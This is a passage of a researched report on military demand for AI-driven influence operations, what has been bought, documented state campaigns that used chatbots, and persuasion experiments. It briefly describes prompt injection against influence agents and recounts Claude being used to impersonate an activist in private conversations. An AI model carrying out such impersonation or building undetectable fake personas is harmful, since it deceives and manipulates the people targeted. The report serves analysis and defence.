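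SOCOM's spokesman, Dan Lessard, told The Intercept that the command was pursuing "cutting-edge, AI-enabled capabilities" under a Pentagon framework that requires "human oversight and decision-making". He added that SOCOM's online MISO work complies with US law and does not target the American public. He did not say at which point a human decides. Oversight could mean approving a campaign's themes or approving each reply, but only the review of each reply would catch a false claim in a particular post.

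### From understanding audiences to inventing them

SOCOM's interest predates ChatGPT. In 2020, according to The Intercept, SOCOM's commander, General Richard Clarke, said the command would need AI and machine learning for information operations so it could work out what adversaries and populations were thinking. Clarke also spoke of influencing and shaping, but he gave analysis as the reason for needing AI.

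By 2023 SOCOM was asking for "next generation" deepfakes, meaning realistic forged videos (The Intercept, 2023). The Decoder's *Deepfakes to be used by US military for propaganda* quotes SOCOM's wording, which covered "influence operations, digital deception, communication disruption, and disinformation campaigns". In the same announcement, SOCOM asked for sensors that could read people's physical and physiological signals from up to eight feet away, partly to help judge a campaign's effectiveness.

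The Modern War Institute at West Point replied that the document was public and sought bids to fill future gaps, and it questioned the suggestion that the United States was being hypocritical. A government can, without hypocrisy, object to deepfakes aimed at voters and still want to fool an enemy general about where an attack will come. But this defence works better for "digital deception" than for "disinformation campaigns", which could also include deceiving civilians.

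In October 2024, Joint Special Operations Command, part of SOCOM, included fake online personas in a 76-page wish list. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users* (2024) reports that the command wanted personas so convincing that neither humans nor computers could tell they were fake. Personas that met this standard would also defeat the automated detection that social media platforms use against hostile campaigns.

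The Pentagon's Irregular Warfare Technical Support Directorate (IWTSD), which pays for prototypes, has more mundane needs. In *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA) 25S5000*, issued in March 2025, IWTSD asks for tools to "simulate and build target audience profiles" and predict how those audiences will respond to friendly messages, a small version of SOCOM's simulated society. It also asks for automated measures of how well a narrative performs, and for text-to-video software that needs little computing power. Other requests include a leaflet printer that fits in a backpack and weighs under 40 pounds, a device that can direct sound at one person more than 100 metres away, and a tool that checks planned messages against the law and Pentagon policy and cites the relevant rules.

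The requirement for little computing power suggests that some of these users want to run a model on their own equipment, perhaps without a reliable connection. A compact open-weight model would suit them better than the largest model on a frontier company's servers.

Over these years the requests grew from understanding an audience, to forging videos and people, to running much of a campaign. This growth does not show steady progress towards a working system. Deepfakes were on the 2023 list and are still on the 2025 one, which may mean only that SOCOM has not got what it wanted. The lists also follow the available technology, and nobody would have asked for teams of language models in 2020. Special operations leaders fear the technology even though they want it. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports a warning from one of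 them in August 2026.

### What the Pentagon has bought

Actual contracts are smaller and more mundane. IWTSD has published a list of its awards from late 2022 to March 2024, with the amount and a short description of each. Accrete, a New York company whose product Argus monitors social media and other public sources for emerging stories, accounts for much of the rest. SOCOM gave it a contract in 2023, according to Accrete AI's *U.S. Special Operations Command (USSOCOM) Awards Accrete Contract for AI Agent Argus* (2023). Intelligence Community News' *Accrete wins USMC contract for Argus* lists later deals with the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps.

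| Date | Supplier | Buyer | Sum | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 | Moonshot CVE USA | IWTSD | $578,620 | Finding groups at risk of radicalisation or hostile influence, and testing counter-messages |
| Dec 2022 | Ombra | IWTSD | $1,083,633 | Prototypes for psychological operations units, including "influence network development" |
| Feb 2023 | SRI International | IWTSD | $1,422,555 | Mapping real social networks from public and commercial data |
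| Aug 2023 | Accrete (Argus) | SOCOM | Unknown | Detecting disinformation on social media |
| Jan 2024 | Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | IWTSD | $2,326,937 | Models of target audiences, to improve messages |
| 2024 | Accrete (Argus) | Army | "Multi-million" | Organising and analysing social media data for information operations |
| 2025 | Accrete (Argus) | Air Force | Unknown | Moving Argus from prototype to operational use |
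| Aug 2026 | Accrete (Argus) | Marine Corps | $132,300 | Tracking narratives across news, social media and broadcasts |

The Johns Hopkins contract comes closest to what SOCOM described. IWTSD paid for "model/s" that improve the understanding of audiences and the development of messages for influence activities. These could be software that drafts text, or statistical models that a human writer uses to find out which themes appeal to whom. Moonshot's project also involves messages, but its purpose was to counter other people's campaigns. Ombra's is hard to classify, because building an "influence network" could involve software, people or both.

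The other tools in the table are for monitoring. Argus transcribes and translates foreign video, picks out objects and likely locations, and shows analysts how a story is spreading. SOCOM has also given Aptima a small-business research award for a system that tracks how narratives change and how audiences engage with them. In 2023 Accrete sold Argus as a way to detect disinformation, and by 2026 the company was selling it as "Argus for Cognitive Advantage". The new name echoes NATO's vocabulary, but the product still mostly helps analysts understand what is going on.

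Monitoring can support persuasion campaigns as well as defence against them. A force that knows which stories are spreading in a town, who spreads them and who listens also knows whom to address and what to say. The listed purchases therefore include much of what a campaign needs except the text, which any competent general-purpose chatbot could write.

None of IWTSD's descriptions names an underlying language model, and neither does Accrete's 2026 announcement. Potomac Officers Club's *Accrete Secures US Army Contract to Boost Argus Social's Capabilities* describes Accrete's technology, which the company calls "Knowledge Engines", as proprietary, but a proprietary product can still rely on someone else's model. Smack Technologies, for example, has a SOCOM contract worth up to $7.5 million for military planning software unrelated to influence. *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype*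 (Vincent, 2026) reports that the company told DefenseScoop it mainly uses small models of its own and gives a third-party language model a "narrowly scoped" role in limited instances. The article does not identify the third party.

Even the basic facts of an award can be uncertain. Accrete announced the Marine Corps contract as sole-source, meaning no rival could bid, but GovContractFinder's *Accrete Argus for Social Media Intelligence* (2026) lists it as full and open competition.

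### The National Center for Narrative Intelligence

The largest recent sum with a clear link to cognitive warfare is for research. *Le Pentagone muscle la contre-influence via le National Center for Narrative Intelligence* (Intelligence Online, September 2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to release $6 million to strengthen the National Center for Narrative Intelligence, which dates from 2023 and belongs to the University of Mississippi. Cleveland chairs the centre and Brookes runs it. Congress told the Pentagon to assess the value of "narrative intelligence".

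A notice published by NJIT, a university in New Jersey, describes a grant for fiscal 2026 that would pay academic partners to train people, build research infrastructure, form networks and provide "strategic analysis" for the Pentagon's leaders. The National Center for Narrative Intelligence's *About the Center* describes the centre's work as analysing stories and responding to harmful disinformation. Neither description includes writing propaganda, so the $6 million is evidence of demand for monitoring and expertise.

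The money could still help create a market. Joe Stradinger, who created the centre, also founded a company called Edge Theory, according to the introduction to Small Wars Journal's *Joe Stradinger on Narrative Intelligence* (2026), an interview about how adversaries "weaponize" stories. There is nothing improper in that, since someone who believes in a field may well start both a centre and a business in it. Graduates of such a programme will probably want tools of this kind when they reach the Pentagon, and small specialist firms are better placed than frontier companies to sell them.

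### NATO asks for an agent

In March 2026 two NATO headquarters, ACT in Norfolk and Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe in Belgium, announced a competition for "Agentic AI for Cognitive Warfare". The winning tool should "autonomously identify target audiences, craft personalized messaging, and adapt strategies in real time", according to NATO (2026). This is the clearest request for persuasive AI from any NATO body, and it resembles SOCOM's request.

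Washington Technology's *NATO wants AI that can get in the enemy's head* (2026) gives the aims as weakening the cohesion of enemy forces, damaging the credibility of their leaders and slowing their decisions. The intended audiences include military commanders and the wider defence and security apparatus. That is narrower than SOCOM's "entire societies", although NATO also wants the tool to adapt to "changing societal contexts", which sounds less purely military. NATO wants "human-led judgment plus AI-enabled scale and synthesis", so a human would presumably have to approve what the software "autonomously" proposes. That would be hard to do for personalised messages that change in real time, which is also the problem with SOCOM's promise of oversight.

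NATO's pitch contest, which was open to American companies, ruled out anything that would take more than 12 months to field after the finals in Rennes on 28 May. NATO preferred a basic working version in under three months. That schedule favours companies that build on existing models, because three months is too short to train a frontier model from scratch.

Under the notice, NATO would choose up to ten finalists and then winners, but it made no commitment to a later contract and would not pay anyone's costs. In a July 2026 request titled *Agentic Communication Information Platform*, the alliance's communications agency, NCIA, only asked industry what was available, and at what price, for a system that monitors public sources and sends alerts to laptops and phones. Member governments do most of NATO's buying, so these notices from alliance bodies are weak evidence of what Britain, France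 or Germany have bought for their own forces.

### Slow buying and duplicate buying

In 2025, RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, looked into why the US military's contracts for these tools are small if it wants them so much. Its researchers interviewed 18 experts from the Pentagon, industry and government research organisations, and held a workshop with 24 people from the military's influence organisations, according to the Information Professionals Association's *RAND Report Recommends Plan for DOD Influence Activities to Leverage Generative AI*.

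RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025) found too little investment, piecemeal buying and no common plan. It also found that acquisition staff and the tools' users don't talk to each other enough. Buyers often lack the technical knowledge to judge a tool and have no standard criteria for doing so. Users lack training and are unsure what they are allowed to do.

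Each way of buying has a drawback. The Pentagon's special route for software adapts well to changing needs but is still slow. A unit can buy a commercial product faster from its operating budget, with fewer approvals, but then several units buy the same product and have to renew it every year. "Other transaction" agreements, such as SOCOM's deal with Smack, are exempt from several contracting rules and attract companies that do not normally work for the military. They are also exempt from some reporting requirements, so outsiders learn less about them.

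Duplication was already a problem in 2024, when an earlier RAND report, *Acquiring Publicly Available Information Analytic Tools in a Proprietary Marketplace* (Marcellino, Schwille and colleagues, 2024), recommended that the Army put one organisation in charge of coordinating its purchases of tools for analysing public information.

As a remedy, RAND proposes that the Pentagon should buy broadly useful products such as ChatGPT centrally, while individual units should acquire specialised ones. RAND's example of a specialised tool is Ghost Machine, which the Army developed itself and which helps soldiers deceive enemy soldiers by "mimicking, targeting, and influencing" them. Ghost Machine shows that a military can make an influence tool without a large contract that anyone would notice.

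RAND expects AI to multiply what influence staff already do but add little that is new. The gains it lists are a faster pace, larger campaigns and better quality, "and, thus, influence". Better quality includes persuasive skill, but any fluent model would bring the faster pace and larger campaigns.

The US military is badly placed to put financial pressure on frontier companies in this area because it cannot define what it needs and spreads small sums over many suppliers. RAND also rules out commercial cloud storage for training data. If the Pentagon follows that advice, a unit that wants to train a model on its own records will need one that can run on government systems. This could be an open-weight model or a frontier company's model installed there. The military's bargaining position would change if the Pentagon adopted RAND's main recommendations, which are to write formal requirements,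 invest more and coordinate purchases. Demand would then be larger, and companies deciding whether to refuse would know exactly what the military wanted.

RAND's participants work amid the disorder, so they can describe it reliably. They are less reliable on whether the military needs generative AI for influence at all, because many belong to the organisations that would receive it.

### Does the military need AI for influence?

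William Marcellino, who led the earlier RAND report, argues for AI at scale by pointing to what rivals are doing. He told The Intercept that groups tied to the Chinese state "have explicitly designed AI at-scale systems for public opinion warfare". Leaked documents from GoLaxy, the Chinese company that Krewson also cites, give this claim some support. Whether it justifies AI at scale depends on what countering such campaigns involves. Brett Benson, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, and Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, wrote about the same company and called for a coordinated effort to map and counter foreign AI propaganda. Their proposal supports buying something like Argus, but not a system that singles out individual critics and tries to change their opinions.

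Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks the distinction between offensive and defensive uses will not hold, because they are "two sides of the same coin". Khlaaf is right about software that writes messages, since a program that can write a rebuttal to a Russian story can just as easily write the story. The objection is weaker for detection. A tool that can recognise coordinated accounts cannot necessarily run them, although its findings would help someone choose targets.

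In *Channeling Augustus*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Erol Yayboke argues that the United States should go on the offensive. He thinks commentators pay too much attention to what AI can write and too little to whom a message reaches and when. Censorship in China, Russia and Iran has split the internet into separate spaces that outsiders struggle to see into. Yayboke would use AI agents to find the influential sources, check one another's work and keep the list up to date. After humans had approved the sources, other agents would scrape them, flag shifts in mood and suggest when and where to place a message. Agents could also write the message, but that comes last.

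Yayboke writes that models like Claude and ChatGPT are "extremely useful" but will not reliably find and analyse good sources on their own. If he is right, the shortage is of data about the audience, and a frontier company would be supplying one component. It would face pressure to permit this use of its model, but there would be little need for it to make the model more persuasive. Yayboke is chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, so he may not be a disinterested judge of how much the government should spend on AI for this purpose.

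He would forbid using these tools at home or for anything that encourages harm to civilians, and would keep humans in control at several points. But he adds that Washington need not "play fair" with foreign targets that show no restraint themselves. What this would allow depends on who the targets are. SOCOM's document mentions critics, groups and whole societies, and most of these people are civilians.

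Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, who once advised the Pentagon on cybersecurity, doubts that any of it will work. Russia has automated parts of its influence operations, and Brooking says the program is "not very good". Earlier American campaigns online achieved little and embarrassed the Pentagon when they were exposed. Brooking also expects AI to make planners worse at their jobs, because officers who know little about a country will ask a model about its "hearts and minds" and get answers that tend to confirm what they already believe. SOCOM's simulated societies could make this worse, since planners might treat the agreement of simulated people as evidence about real ones.

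Khlaaf also raises a security problem. Researchers have repeatedly shown that outsiders can hijack agentic systems, for example by planting instructions in text that the system reads. An influence agent would constantly read posts by hostile strangers, one of whom might get it to reveal who runs it or to publish something its owners never intended.

Brooking's evidence covers campaigns up to 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. It is also mostly about whole campaigns, which can fail because nobody sees the posts, and better models may improve the writing without improving the distribution. Even if the tools turn out to be useless, a command that believes its rivals have an advantage may still press companies for them.

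### What the records leave out

The public record is thin partly because a standard SOCOM contract clause, printed in *Part 5652*, forbids contractors to release even unclassified information about a contract without written approval. They must request approval at least 60 days ahead, and they need specific permission to link SOCOM with a contractor at all. The same restriction applies to subcontractors. A contract for monitoring disinformation is easier to announce than one for writing propaganda. If SOCOM takes this into account when approving announcements, the published awards will tend to make its purchases look more defensive than they are.

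Procurement records show even less about classified work. The award to Ombra was meant to prepare for "follow-on development and integration of classified systems", so readers can't follow the project past that point. The Department of Defense's *Performance Work Statement* (2022) for a support contract at the Pentagon's Influence and Perception Management Office describes the work only in broad terms, as "specialized and sensitive" help with policy, operations and analysis.

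Large service contracts can also obscure individual purchases because of their size. SOSi (2024) announced that it was a major subcontractor on a $493 million SOCOM order, under which it would provide "vital technical and mission support services". The announcement neither suggests nor rules out influence work. An order that large could include a modest influence project, or the licence for whatever AI model the subcontractor's staff use, without either being noticeable.

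General-purpose licences are the largest gap in procurement records for anyone interested in frontier companies. RAND wants the Pentagon to buy tools like ChatGPT centrally and make them widely available. A psychological operations unit with a licence could ask the model to translate a leaflet, profile an audience or draft a hundred replies, but the contract would still describe an office assistant and no new purchase would be recorded. The company might see the requests if the model ran on the company's servers, but perhaps not if it ran on a classified network. The evidence would be in usage logs, which neither the military nor the companies normally publish.

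## What is known of AI in real influence operations

The argument that the United States needs persuasive AI depends partly on how its rivals have already used it. The public evidence comes from leaked company papers, AI developers who close abusive accounts and publish their findings, and researchers who trace campaigns across social media. It documents plenty of AI use but includes almost nothing on whether it changed anyone's mind.

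### What GoLaxy claimed and what it did

The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, founded GoLaxy in Beijing, but the company now says it is independent of the government. According to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), an employee unhappy about pay and conditions appears to have leaked the company's internal documents. The documents reached Brett Goldstein, who studied them with Brett Benson at Vanderbilt University. The university later published them as *The GoLaxy Documents*.

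The papers describe a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro. It collects posts in bulk, including 1.8 million articles a day from the Chinese app WeChat, and uses them to build profiles of individuals. It then produces messages to suit each target and posts them from fake accounts designed to escape detection. GoLaxy claims to hold profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress. It also claims that GoPro can already target people in real time and has produced "certain political effects".

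Some of the papers look like sales presentations, so some exaggeration is likely. Most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, and Goldstein says the technical diagrams show older kinds of neural network. He and Benson inferred the move to generative AI largely from GoLaxy's website, which mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The papers are therefore good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build but weaker evidence that a language model was writing its propaganda.

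The campaigns they describe had modest or unknown results. During China's Covid lockdowns, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of Chinese pandemic policy, but public opposition eventually forced the government to drop the policy. In Hong Kong, GoLaxy identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts and pushed messages that played down opposition to the 2020 national security law. Before Taiwan's 2024 election, GoLaxy recommended messages that could exploit divisions among voters, though it is unclear whether GoPro wrote or distributed any of them. The party Beijing opposed stayed in power, but in a weaker position. GoLaxy denies building a bot network or working on any election, and former American officials told The New York Times they had seen no GoLaxy campaign in the United States.

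Goldstein and Benson have become more cautious in their claims about GoLaxy. In an August 2025 essay carried by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), they wrote that GoLaxy was already running a new, subtler kind of influence operation. That October, in the Lawfare podcast *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), Benson said that the papers claim success in Hong Kong but nobody has analysed the claim objectively. He described most of the evidence on effectiveness as "purely anecdotal".

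GoLaxy is also less unusual than the publicity suggests. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, used Chinese company websites and procurement records to describe a large, competitive market in which thousands of government bodies pay firms to monitor and steer public opinion. Most of the commenting systems on sale help manage human commentators, and fully autonomous ones still seem to be in testing. Ohlberg cites other researchers who found that the fake accounts in GoLaxy's files were at an early stage. She expects language models to help these firms most abroad, because the firms have too few staff who can write well in foreign languages. But the firms designed their products for China, where the authorities can also delete opposing posts, which they generally cannot do on Western platforms.

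### What OpenAI and Anthropic have caught

AI developers can see influence operations more directly than readers of leaked papers can, because they see what their customers ask for. When they suspect a covert campaign, they search the internet for the text their model wrote and check who posted it. OpenAI published three reports on such campaigns in 2026: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* in February, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* in June and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* in August. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which describes nine cases.

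Both companies rate campaigns on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One campaigns stay on one platform and reach nobody outside it. Category Two campaigns run on several platforms but still have no real audience. Category Three campaigns show some sign of a real audience, and Category Four campaigns get coverage in mainstream media. The table lists the cases with the clearest links to states.

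| Operation | Report | What the model did | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese police "cyber special operations" | OpenAI, February | Edited progress reports; refused to plan a smear campaign | Mostly little or no engagement |
| Rybar, a Russian network | OpenAI, February | Wrote and translated posts and comments | High Category Three |
| Articles for African readers, likely from Russia | OpenAI, February | Wrote articles and posts | Low Category Four |
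| Chinese campaigns on American data centres and tariffs | OpenAI, June | Wrote comments and drew cartoons | Category One |
| "International Burke Institute", promoted from Russia | OpenAI, August | Wrote promotional posts | Low Category Three |
| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic | Anthropic, September | Wrote scripts, staff contracts and appraisals | Category Four |
| Russian state media newsrooms | Anthropic, September | Wrote articles, captions and voiceovers | From about 2,000 views on Telegram to live broadcast |
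| Three Iranian propaganda bodies | Anthropic, September | Planned campaigns, designed personas, adapted messages | Category Three |
| UAE campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Anthropic, September | Wrote briefings, dossiers and UN testimony | Category Three |

OpenAI and Anthropic found most of these operations through their own monitoring, and some through tips. Meta pointed OpenAI to the African articles, and investigators at All Eyes on Wagner pointed Anthropic to the radio station. Neither company measured whether any audience changed its opinions.

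In most of the cases, the model did routine office work. The Russian-speaking manager behind the radio operation supplied talking points, and Claude, Anthropic's model, turned them into scripts that read like local journalism. Claude also drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and helped score employees to decide whom to dismiss. The operation reached Category Four because an FM station broadcast the scripts every day. Anthropic found the same pattern across its cases, with the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material.

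Publishing a large volume of content achieved little by itself. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and had more than 250 fake accounts to comment on them. Anthropic found little sign of real readers and rated the operation Category Two.

A user linked to Rybar asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different accounts. The most successful got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than whether AI had written the text. The test is imperfect because the tweets were not identical, but small differences in wording are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

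The Chinese police case has the most revealing figures, because the user asked ChatGPT to polish internal reports. In one of them, a unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3 per cent) drew more than 300 shares or comments. The same user also asked ChatGPT to help discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign apparently went ahead without it. OpenAI found memes and videos that matched the plan, most of them with no shares or likes. The user's reports also described experiments with Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. If such substitutes are easy to find, one would expect a campaign to go ahead despite a refusal.

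These police operations were harmful despite low engagement, because some of their tactics silence people without persuading anyone. The user described flooding platforms with false complaints to get dissidents' accounts restricted, publishing a fake obituary of one critic, and impersonating American immigration officials to frighten another. OpenAI could confirm only some of this, but one dissident's X account was restricted.

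The closest case to SOCOM's idea of a message tailored to one critic came from an opposition movement rather than a government. Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, whose members live largely in exile. Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style, and then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic could tell, the contacts did not know that AI was involved. The operators also drew up psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two, but the scale was designed to measure public spread, so it is a poor measure of private conversations and the rating would have been the same even if one of them had won over an Iranian official.

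### AI-made material in the 2026 war with Iran

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes covert accounts with possible Iranian links that were using ChatGPT before the war. The wartime evidence comes from Anthropic, which closed three accounts it tied to named Iranian propaganda institutions. The operators told Claude where they worked, although they had used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their location because Iranians cannot officially use the model.

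They described their programme as "soft war" or "cognitive warfare". One of them, whom Anthropic linked to a director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory, used Claude to write in the official voice of a spokesman for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In a campaign during the war, the network also attributed false claims to American research institutions, including RAND and Brookings.

Channels sympathetic to the Guards posted some of the three operations' content on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging platform. The audience there was Persian-speaking and largely domestic, so these posts are weak evidence that the content affected Americans or Israelis. Anthropic did not report the wartime material's reach separately. Claude does not generate images, so records of its use cannot be used to assess faked pictures or video of the fighting.

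### The American record

American campaigns have had just as much trouble finding an audience. In August 2022 the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, described a Pentagon-linked operation involving well over 100 accounts that Twitter and Meta had taken down. Some of its fake personas linked to websites sponsored by US Central Command. In *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, DiResta (2026), who co-wrote the study, mentions AI only as the source of profile photographs of people who did not exist. The accounts occasionally spread wild rumours, such as a claim that the bodies of Afghan refugees had come back from Iran with organs missing. Almost nobody responded. The Pentagon then reportedly ordered a review of its clandestine influence work, partly because fake personas could damage American credibility even when their messages were true.

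In June 2024, Reuters reported on a more dangerous campaign, in which the US military secretly tried to turn Filipinos against China's Sinovac Covid vaccine. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched descriptions from former military officials. The campaign ran from 2020 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Reuters describes fake personas and slogans rather than generative AI. Reuters did not establish how many people, if any, went without a vaccine because of the campaign.

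The latest operation relies on advertising. In April 2026 The Intercept linked an Arabic news site and a Farsi one to the Pentagon, and DiResta then traced a network of seven. The Intercept's two sites disclose American government funding but do not mention the military. Several of the seven share a tracking tag with an older site that named Central Command as its sponsor. Google advertisements for all seven are bought by General Dynamics Information Technology, the contractor that ran SOCOM's original foreign-language news sites from about 2008. DiResta cautions that these links do not prove who directs the sites.

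Posts from the sites' main X accounts received more than 67 million views. Over 56 million of those views were of 227 tweets from the Spanish-language account of Entorno Diario, a site aimed at Latin America. These tweets averaged nearly 250,000 views each, while those from an English account with similar content averaged 18. DiResta infers that someone paid to promote the Spanish tweets. She cannot confirm this because X has no searchable archive of advertisements, but the views collapsed whenever the apparent promotion stopped.

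AI had little visible part in this. At least one of the sites used an AI-generated newscaster on Instagram, but DiResta does not report any AI-written articles. About a third of the Entorno Diario articles she recovered came from the news agency Agence France-Presse, and most of the rest carried the names of journalists, some of whom she could not trace. The content was mostly accurate, and she found one major factual error in 42 promoted articles. The slant came from selection and framing. About 70 per cent of 553 recovered articles mentioned China, and none appeared to show its role in the region favourably. One article linked a woman's murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital, because the ambulance had to take her somewhere further away.

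Twenty-four readers asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check Entorno Diario's claims. Grok assessed the claims one at a time, but in the replies DiResta reviewed, it never identified the American government as the funder.

The US military therefore got its largest known online audience by paying for it, using conventional articles and little AI. That weakens the case for a more persuasive model, because the problem in 2022 was too few readers. Yet Joint Special Operations Command still asked for undetectable AI personas in October 2024, more than a year after the first of the new sites appeared. The military may have wanted better personas partly because the old ones had failed.

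### Why reach is not persuasion

A view means that a post appeared on someone's screen. The person may have scrolled past it, already agreed with it, or come away more hostile to it. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, but people who subscribe to a pro-Russian channel probably need little persuading. One person responded to a promoted Entorno Diario post by asking who was paying to advertise it.

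View counts can also be fake. Anthropic closed an account that a Turkish company had used to build an election manipulation service for Malaysia, with about 1,000 fake accounts. The service's control panel let users choose how many artificial views to send to each target, and one request was for a million on the prime minister's account. A client who saw only the totals could easily mistake these views for real popularity.

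To measure persuasion, researchers would need to know who saw a campaign and what those people would have thought without it. Benson told Rozenshtein and colleagues that researchers often cannot find out even who saw it, because they have to find the fake accounts before they can study their audience. Election results do not help much, since Taiwan's governing party won in 2024 but might have won by more without the covert campaigning against it.

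The people who run campaigns also give unreliable accounts of them. In the same discussion, DiResta said that leaked papers from contractors are full of bragging, and that Chinese ones tend to count messages sent rather than responses received. Goldstein described an experiment in which his team used people's LinkedIn profiles to write them individual invitations to present a paper, followed up with an AI-generated phone call, and got 70 to 80 per cent of them to click. That result raises serious concerns about fraud and espionage, but getting someone to click on a flattering invitation is much easier than changing their political opinion.

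### What investigators cannot see

OpenAI and Anthropic see only the accounts on their own services. Neither can see a police unit that runs DeepSeek on its own computers, and OpenAI learned of the campaign against Takaichi only because someone sought help with the paperwork for it. Anthropic says that once an operation's content is published, it relies on public posts and other people's research to follow what happens. Operations can also have low reach because they were caught early, since several of Anthropic's cases ended before they had time to build an audience.

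The operations that investigators discover are probably weaker than average, because careless operators are easier to catch. They might name their employer to the chatbot, reuse the same hashtag or publish near-identical articles within minutes of each other. Fewer people are also looking now. The Stanford Internet Observatory has closed, some platforms have cut the teams that searched for covert campaigns, and the Trump administration has dismantled the government units that warned the public about them.

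This can explain only so much hidden success. A campaign that changed a whole country's opinion would have to reach many people, and some of its claims or slogans would probably turn up in ordinary conversation. DiResta said in 2025 that she could not recall a Chinese network going viral in that way. Quiet persuasion of a few hundred officials or soldiers would be much harder to notice, and is closer to what NATO asked for in its 2026 competition.

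The companies' interests affect the record too. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in publicising the foreign accounts covered in its June report, which criticised data centres and OpenAI itself. But the company rated the campaigns Category One and acknowledged that they exploited existing public concerns. None of the four 2026 reports describes an American military operation. The military may not use these models for influence work, may have permission to do so, or may use them where the developer cannot see.

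### Whether rivals have an advantage to match

China, Russia and Iran have all adopted AI for influence operations. It saves them labour, particularly in foreign languages, which gives them an advantage over their own earlier campaigns. An advantage over the United States is much harder to find in these cases, because nobody has shown that the AI-assisted campaigns changed more minds than the earlier ones, or that they changed American audiences' views at all.

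When rivals reached large audiences, they used radio stations, state broadcasters and accounts that already had followers. To match that reach, the United States would have to pay for distribution, which the Pentagon's contractors already appear to do. The cases also support spending on detection, because investigators depend heavily on operators' mistakes. They give little reason to think the United States needs a more persuasive model.

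This could change quickly. Apart from one case of illicit copying, the misuse that Anthropic reported in September involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos. The cases are therefore a poor test of what the best models could do in a campaign. A military planner could fairly object that by the time someone measures a large effect, it will be too late to prepare.

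Benson told Rozenshtein and colleagues that GoLaxy's planners make a similar case in one of the company's strategy papers, justifying its work on the grounds that the United States does the same and China has to catch up. Each country can therefore cite the other's programme as a reason to expand its own, even if neither programme persuades many people.

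## What experiments show about how well AI persuades

View counts cannot measure persuasion, so researchers run experiments in which they control who hears an argument. Experiments published since 2024 have included more than 100,000 participants in total. In most of them, a chatbot argues about politics with a paid volunteer, which is quite different from what SOCOM has in mind. Still, these experiments are the best public evidence on how persuasive current models are and what makes them persuasive.

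### How a persuasion experiment works

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study, with nearly 77,000 adult participants in Britain. Each participant first rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100 and was then randomly assigned to a treatment or control group. The treatment group exchanged between two and ten messages with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the statement again, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. For example, if the treatment group averages 58 and the control group 49, the effect is nine percentage points.

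Random assignment ensures that, apart from chance differences, the groups differ only in the conversation. Researchers include a control group because people often change their answers for other reasons, such as having had a few more minutes to think. The first rating makes the estimate more precise and lets researchers check whether opponents changed their views more than supporters did.

Some researchers instead report the share of people who support a policy, which can make the same shift look larger or smaller. If anyone above 50 on the scale counts as a supporter, a person who moves from 45 to 55 is counted as a new supporter, while a person who moves from 10 to 40 is not, despite moving three times as far.

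### From articles to conversations

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to compare AI-written articles with real covert propaganda. It tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, and is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that probably came from Iran or Russia, had GPT-3 write articles on the same topics, and surveyed 8,221 Americans in December 2021. Among people who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4 per cent agreed with the article's main claim, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who read the real propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version.

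With better instructions and only the best of three GPT-3 articles on each topic, agreement rose to 52.7 per cent. But the researchers used the survey results to pick the best articles, and a propagandist would not have those results in advance. Some of the claims were also obscure, such as one that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. Few readers probably had a firm view on that, so a single article could change their opinions considerably.

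*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-written messages shifted opinion on disputed policies, including an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax. *Generative propaganda*, a study of a Russian-backed website, found that AI helped the site publish more articles on a wider range of subjects.

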